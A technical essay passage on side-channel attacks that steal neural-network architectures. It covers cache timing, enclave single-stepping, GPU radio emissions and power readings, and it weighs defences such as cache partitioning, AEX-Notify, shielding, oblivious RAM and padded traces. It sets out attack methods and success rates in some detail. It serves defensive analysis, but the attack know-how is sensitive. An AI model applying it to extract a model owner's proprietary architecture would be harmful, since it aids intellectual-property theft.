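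Their other suggestion is to make the matrices smaller, because the attack gives only a range for dimensions that are small compared with a block. They propose doing this through quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. But quantisation reduces the memory a matrix occupies without changing its dimensions, which the attack estimates. It might help if the library then used larger blocks. Even so, they expect it to protect only layers with small matrices, typically the last few in a convolutional network.

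In the team's tests of Intel's MKL library, Prime+Probe left 5.7 × 10¹⁵ possible architectures for ResNet-50, compared with 6,144 for Flush+Reload, because Prime+Probe cannot easily follow MKL's special method for small matrices. The team estimated that training 6,144 candidates would cost over $884,000 in rented GPU time, compared with about $74,000 for the 512 left with OpenBLAS. These estimates assume two GPU-days of training per candidate, and an attacker could spend less by abandoning poor candidates early.

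## Attacks that obfuscation does not reach, and the cost of removing the leak

Most tests of framework-level defences assume an attacker who uses the victim's machine and reads function calls, cache use or GPU counters. Other attackers need no shared code, control the operating system, or pick up signals with an antenna in the next room. Some of the defences still change the signal that each of these attackers reads, while others have no effect. An owner who expects such an attacker can try to remove the signal instead of disguising it, but this takes more computation or the cooperation of whoever runs the machine.

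### Matching the whole cache trace

DeepRecon works only if the victim and the attacker share a copy of the framework, whose functions Hong and colleagues monitored with Flush+Reload. GANRED, a Prime+Probe attack from 2020, needs no shared library, and its attacker doesn't have to know which function left which trace. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain how it works. The attacker records how the victim's network disturbs the cache over time, runs a network of their own, and compares the two records by their root-mean-square error,

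e = √[ (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ − aᵢ)² ],

where vᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th of n readings from the victim's network and the attacker's. The attacker then changes their own network to make e smaller.

According to Park and colleagues, GANRED tries every candidate for the first layer, keeps the one that matches best, and moves on to the next layer. So with 100 candidates per layer and 16 layers, the attacker tests 1,600 networks instead of 100¹⁶. GANRED recovered the exact structure of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19, none of which has shortcut connections. It has trouble with any layer whose settings are missing from the list of candidates.

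Liu, Zuzak and colleagues also describe a defence called Telepathic Headache, which makes the matrix multiplication library work in a random order. They report that this exponentially increases the number of architectures a Cache Telepathy attacker has to consider. The number of blocks stays the same, but the attacker presumably can no longer tell how many rounds each of the three loops runs. For instance, a multiplication with 24 blocks could have loops of 2, 3 and 4 rounds, or of 1, 4 and 6, or any of 28 other combinations. Sixteen such layers would have 30¹⁶, or about 4 × 10²³, combinations, though many would fail the usual check that one layer's output fits the next layer's input. The defence does not stop GANRED, which does not read the loops.

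Nobody appears to have tested the other framework-level defences against GANRED, but its scoring method suggests how they would do. Suppose a decoy adds a varying amount to each reading, independently of the victim, and the attacker subtracts the average. The expected squared error for each reading is then

(vᵢ − aᵢ)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the decoy's contribution. The second term is the same for every candidate, so over enough runs the best match remains the best match. In practice, uneven slowdowns from the decoy may still put the two records out of alignment.

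Function-preserving rewrites change the signal, but the attacker would still recover the obfuscated architecture, provided the candidates include its layers. Altered schedules should work better at first, because an attacker who uses the compiler's default schedule would compare the victim's signal with the wrong traces. But an attacker who knew how the owner altered the schedules could add the altered versions to the candidates.

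### Stepping through an enclave

Some owners run their networks in an enclave because they don't trust whoever controls the machine. Enclaves that use Intel's SGX technology do not share memory pages with other programs, which rules out Flush+Reload, but the operating system can still interrupt them at any time. The attack by Park and colleagues uses a timer to interrupt the enclave after roughly every instruction and records how long each instruction took.

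A single reading reveals very little, since most instructions take a similar, small number of processor cycles. But a function executes its instructions in a characteristic order, so a long series of readings can identify it. The attack first labels each reading with the function that probably produced it, and the order of the functions shows the layer types. It then counts how often the loops in selected functions run. If the loop that adds biases runs 64 times in a fully connected layer, the layer has 64 outputs.

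The attacker must know which library and version the victim uses, have a copy of the program, and be able to start inferences. Park and colleagues trained their models on 300 random image classifiers and attacked 100 others, averaging 50 traces for each victim.

| Library | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for one network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
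| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

These figures are the shares of layer types and settings that the attack got right, so a reconstruction can score over 90 per cent and still contain errors. The attack always got the number of layers right. With Darknet, it read the size and stride of pooling layers correctly in only 71 per cent of cases, but all the other sizes in at least 96 per cent. The victims came from the same random generator as the training networks, which probably helped. The attack also identified every layer type in LeNet and VGG-7, two small published networks that did not follow the generator's patterns, but it misread settings of two layers in LeNet and one activation function in VGG-7.

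The attack makes several framework-level defences irrelevant. A decoy in another process, like the TinyNets of 2018, would not appear in the trace, because the timer interrupts only the enclave. The attacker also controls the operating system and could refuse to run the decoy. Changing the order of operations in each run might do more, since it would disrupt the averaging of 50 traces, but the attacker could try to identify the functions in each trace before combining them. DNN-Alias makes layers more alike in running time and memory traffic, but a pooling layer would still execute different instructions from a convolution. Park and colleagues tested no countermeasures, so all of this is inference.

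Park and colleagues are sceptical of obfuscation, partly because a rewritten network can itself be worth stealing. They also point out that existing obfuscation tools were not designed with enclaves or single-stepping in mind. Compilers can remove branches that depend on a secret, but Park and colleagues expect little from this because their attack recognises whole series of instructions, not individual branches.

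They recommend AEX-Notify, a countermeasure that acts on the interrupts themselves. After each interruption, a trusted routine inside the enclave prepares the memory pages the program is about to use. This disturbs the timing the attacker relies on to stop the program after a single instruction. AEX-Notify needs a new processor instruction and support in the software used to build the enclave. Intel's development kit has included the routine since version 2.22, but most other enclave development frameworks do not yet support it.

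### Reading a GPU through a wall

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emission vary with what it is doing. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a reprogrammable chip in which convolutions appear as repeated peaks, ReLUs as sharp spikes and softmax layers as smooth curves. The attacker counts layers by counting repetitions, which is harder when the chip does many things in parallel. A co-located attacker can mount a power attack without a probe by using the processor's own power readings, although Intel has since blurred these readings on machines with SGX switched on. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a GPU's power readings for the same kind of attack.

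ModelSpy, the attack in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, is the strongest recent result against neural network architectures running on GPUs. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals whose strength rises and falls with memory traffic. Each layer moves data in its own pattern, so the signal's strength tracks the sequence of layers. The attacker needs an antenna and a radio receiver, which fit in a backpack, but doesn't need an account on the machine or network access.

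Noise is the main difficulty, along with the number of examples needed for training. The team first trained its model on records of memory traffic, which are easy to collect and label, then adjusted it with a smaller set of radio recordings. Across five consumer GPUs, it identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and their settings with 94.0 per cent. Further tests on one of the GPUs, an RTX 3060 Ti, show what weakens the attack:

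| Condition | Layers | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on both, victim uses TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |

At seven metres, accuracy for layers fell to 42.3 per cent. The attack was also less accurate on a GPU it had not been trained on, averaging 70.5 per cent for layers when the training GPU was from a different generation.

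The last two rows of the table come closest to testing changed code against this kind of attack. TensorFlow and PyTorch can run the same layer with different kernels, as a compiler can by using different schedules. An attacker who had never seen the other library's kernels lost 30 percentage points, but retraining recovered nearly all of that loss. An owner who forces unusual schedules might therefore be protected only until the attacker collects examples of them.

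Selective fusion, one of NeurObfuscator's lower-overhead methods, looks even weaker. ModelSpy added combined labels such as "convolution plus ReLU" for networks with fused operations, and its accuracy hardly fell. Its model is less accurate on settings missing from its training data, such as filters with an even width. An owner could exploit this by padding 3 × 3 filters with zeros to 4 × 4, but the attacker could add examples of these to the training data. Other function-preserving rewrites would also change the radio signal, and the attacker would presumably recover the obfuscated architecture from it. Decoy calls on the CPU would leave the GPU's signal almost unchanged.

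The team suggests running dummy inferences on the GPU at the same time as the real one. They cite earlier work as evidence that this can hide electromagnetic leaks, but did not test it against ModelSpy. They warn that it could greatly increase inference time and cost AI companies money. They also suggest jamming the signal. The Wi-Fi test gives some idea of the effect, but the access point interfered little from two metres away. A jammer strong enough to cover the whole signal, from 5 to 6 GHz, would also disrupt Wi-Fi.

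A metal enclosure is the simpler defence against an attacker at a distance. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recommend one in *Kraken*, after detecting leakage of a language model's weights in a GPU's emissions from a metre away, through glass. Their attack targets weights, not architecture. At that distance it needed two million recorded traces and assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, so they do not consider it practical yet. Shielding helps much less against an attacker who can open the machine and hold a probe to the chip. For that attacker, they suggest masking (splitting each number into random parts) or shuffling, which make weights harder to extract but would not necessarily hide the layers.

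### Closing the cache channel

The signal that Flush+Reload uses is the easiest to remove. An owner can build the framework into the network's own program, as deep learning compilers do, so that no other program shares its code. The extra copy takes up some memory but adds no arithmetic. The operator may also have to stop the system from merging identical memory pages, because merging would make the separate copies shared again. Ending library sharing does not rule out Cache Telepathy, which can use Prime+Probe instead, as DeepCache and GANRED do. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that it makes both DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy impossible.

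Cache partitioning also stops Prime+Probe, as long as it covers every level of cache that the attacker can reach. If each program has its own part of the cache, the victim can't evict the attacker's data, so the attacker has nothing to measure. However, each program then has less cache to use. Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, estimate that the feature maps of one VGG16 layer take up about 1 to 6 MB. If four customers shared a 16 MB cache equally, some layers' feature maps would no longer fit, and the processor would have to fetch more data from main memory. The survey by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues gives no measured overhead for networks.

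Only the operator or the chip's designer can partition the cache, so a cloud customer has to ask for it. An enclave's owner can't rely on the operator, because the operator is the suspected attacker. Partitioning also doesn't protect against single-stepping or electromagnetic measurements taken with an antenna.

The survey describes two weaker measures at the same level. One makes the processor's clock less precise or limits how often a program can read it, which deprives the attacker of accurate timings. The other looks for attacks in progress. CacheShield, for example, tracks a program's cache misses and processor cycles and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Detection may help protect a cryptographic key that takes many runs to steal, but Hong and colleagues needed only one inference to recover an architecture, so the alarm would have to go off before that inference finished.

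### Hiding memory addresses

Oblivious RAM hides which piece of data a program uses. It keeps moving data to new addresses and adds dummy reads and writes, so that an observer can't link an address to its contents. DeepCache simulated a version called PathORAM, which needed at least six times as many cache accesses. This overhead grows with the size of the memory.

Oblivious RAM gives strong protection, but only for memory addresses. It does not hide how many accesses a layer makes or how long they take, so an owner who also wanted to hide layer sizes would have to pad the number and timing of accesses. Nor would it hide instructions from a single-stepping attacker unless it also covered the program's code and the program executed the same instructions for every architecture.

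DNNCloak aims for less protection, with less overhead. Che and Wang designed it for accelerators, chips built to run neural networks, and for an attacker who taps the wires between the chip and its memory. Encryption hides the data on these wires but not the addresses. The attacker can tell where a new layer starts because that layer reads what the previous one has just written. The attacker can also work out the layer's size from the amount of memory it uses, and its type from how often it accesses memory. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutions made about 95 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers about 32.

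The design therefore changes the hardware. It divides each convolution into a random number of smaller ones, 32 on average in the strongest setting. It keeps a random part of each result in a 32 KB buffer on the chip, so the attacker sees less data than the layer uses. It adds dummy accesses to pooling layers until they are as busy as convolutions, and scrambles the addresses. It also shuffles the weights within each filter and encrypts only the shuffling key.

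Che and Wang simulated the time spent on memory accesses for four image classifiers and compared it with an unprotected accelerator:

| Protection | Memory time, average of four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Encrypting all weights | 1.59 |
| Encrypting 40% of the weights | 1.22 |
| DNNCloak | 1.26 |
| DNNCloak, with the smallest 40% of weights set to zero | 0.86 |

The time saving in the last figure, which is the paper's headline result, comes from pruning (removing weights close to zero). The unprotected accelerator in the comparison did not prune. An owner could prune an unprotected network too, so 1.26 is a fairer estimate of the protection's overhead. With both protection and pruning, the two VGG networks needed about 0.7 times the original memory time, while AlexNet and LeNet still needed slightly more than the original. None of these figures is a total running time, and nobody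 in the study built the hardware.

The main evidence for DNNCloak's protection is that, in its strongest setting, it increases the number of possible structures for an attacker observing AlexNet from 24 to 1.28 × 10¹³. As with shuffled operations, the attacker doesn't necessarily have to try them all. For example, the small convolutions that belong to one layer use the same filters, and an attacker might find a way to group them by size or timing.

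Che and Wang also trained the structures that an attacker would see. Accuracy on a task with 100 classes fell from 57.3 per cent for the original AlexNet to 0.91 per cent for the most heavily divided version, about the same as random guessing. They attribute this to overfitting, but accuracy that low suggests the network did not learn at all, and a different training procedure might change the result. They criticise NeurObfuscator for giving thieves a new target, but the same criticism applies to their own design unless the divided networks are useless to a thief.

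### A fixed trace

A framework can also remove differences between networks by always doing the same work. Suppose a network has four layers that take 1, 2, 4 and 9 units of time. If the framework pads every layer to 9 units, the network takes 36 units instead of 16, or 2.25 times as long. In general, for L layers with costs c₁ to c_L, the running time grows by a factor of

L · max(c) / Σ cᵢ,

which is the cost of the largest layer divided by the average. Networks with one very large layer therefore suffer most.

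The attacker can still count four layers. To hide the depth of every network with up to six layers, the framework would have to add two dummy layers, which brings the total to 54 units, or about 3.4 times the original. The padded layers must also look the same in every way the attacker can measure. If a pooling layer calls a different function from a convolution, the attacker can tell them apart even when their running times are equal.

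A defender who accepts some leakage can save time. If the framework pads each layer to either 4 or 9 units, the example takes 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 21 units, or 1.31 times the original. The attacker then learns which layers are large. Four layers with two possible durations each give 2⁴ = 16 possible traces, so the maximal leakage is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however many runs the attacker observes.

The framework could instead cut all the layers into equal pieces. With one-unit pieces, the example becomes 16 identical pieces and needs no padding. If nothing else distinguishes the pieces, the attacker learns only the total amount of work. But every piece takes time to start and to join to the others, as with NeurObfuscator's branching.

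If the defender only wants to hide which of several networks is running, the layers within a network can differ as long as every network produces the same trace. This is the condition for oblivious execution. The VGG family shows how function-preserving rewrites could achieve it. VGG-11 has eight convolutions and VGG-19 has sixteen, but the corresponding stages have the same widths, so the owner can give VGG-11 exactly the architecture of VGG-19 by inserting eight identity layers with 3 × 3 filters. Run with the same code, the two would make the same function calls and read memory in the same order. With standard 224-pixel images, the convolutions of VGG-11 need about 7.5 billion multiplications and those of VGG-19 about 19.5 billion, so the disguise multiplies the arithmetic for VGG-11 by 2.6 and adds none for VGG-19.

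No one appears to have published a test of this disguise. In principle, it should work against Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe and single-stepping, because the enclave would execute the same instructions, although single-stepping might detect small differences in timing. An antenna or a power probe might still reveal the disguise, because the weights of an identity layer are nearly all zero, and Horvath and colleagues show that a GPU's emission depends partly on the numbers it multiplies. The disguise is also of limited use for a custom design, which has no family of plausible alternatives unless the owner invents one.

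### Who has to act

| Measure | What it guarantees if it works | Known or estimated cost | Who has to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of the library | No Flush+Reload on the library | Some memory | The network's owner |
| Cache partitioning | No leak through the partitioned cache | Less cache for each program | Cloud operator or chip designer |
| AEX-Notify | No formal guarantee; disrupts single-stepping | No figure for networks | Chip maker and enclave developer |
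| Metal shielding | No usable signal at a distance | The enclosure | Whoever houses the machine |
| Oblivious RAM | Hides addresses, not the number of accesses | At least 6 times the cache accesses in a simulation | Chip designer or program developer |
| DNNCloak | No formal guarantee; many more candidates | 1.26 times the memory time in a simulation | Accelerator designer |
| Fixed trace | Identical traces for a chosen set of networks | 2.25 times the running time in the example with four layers | Framework developer or owner |

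A customer who rents a cloud machine can deploy only the first and last of these measures without help, and may be able to use AEX-Notify if the processor supports it. The private copy adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out. Whether a fixed trace is worth more than twice the computation depends on how many different networks the owner could plausibly be running. A company that owns its machines can also keep strangers off them. It then has no co-located attacker to fear unless one breaks in, and can spend its money on shielding.
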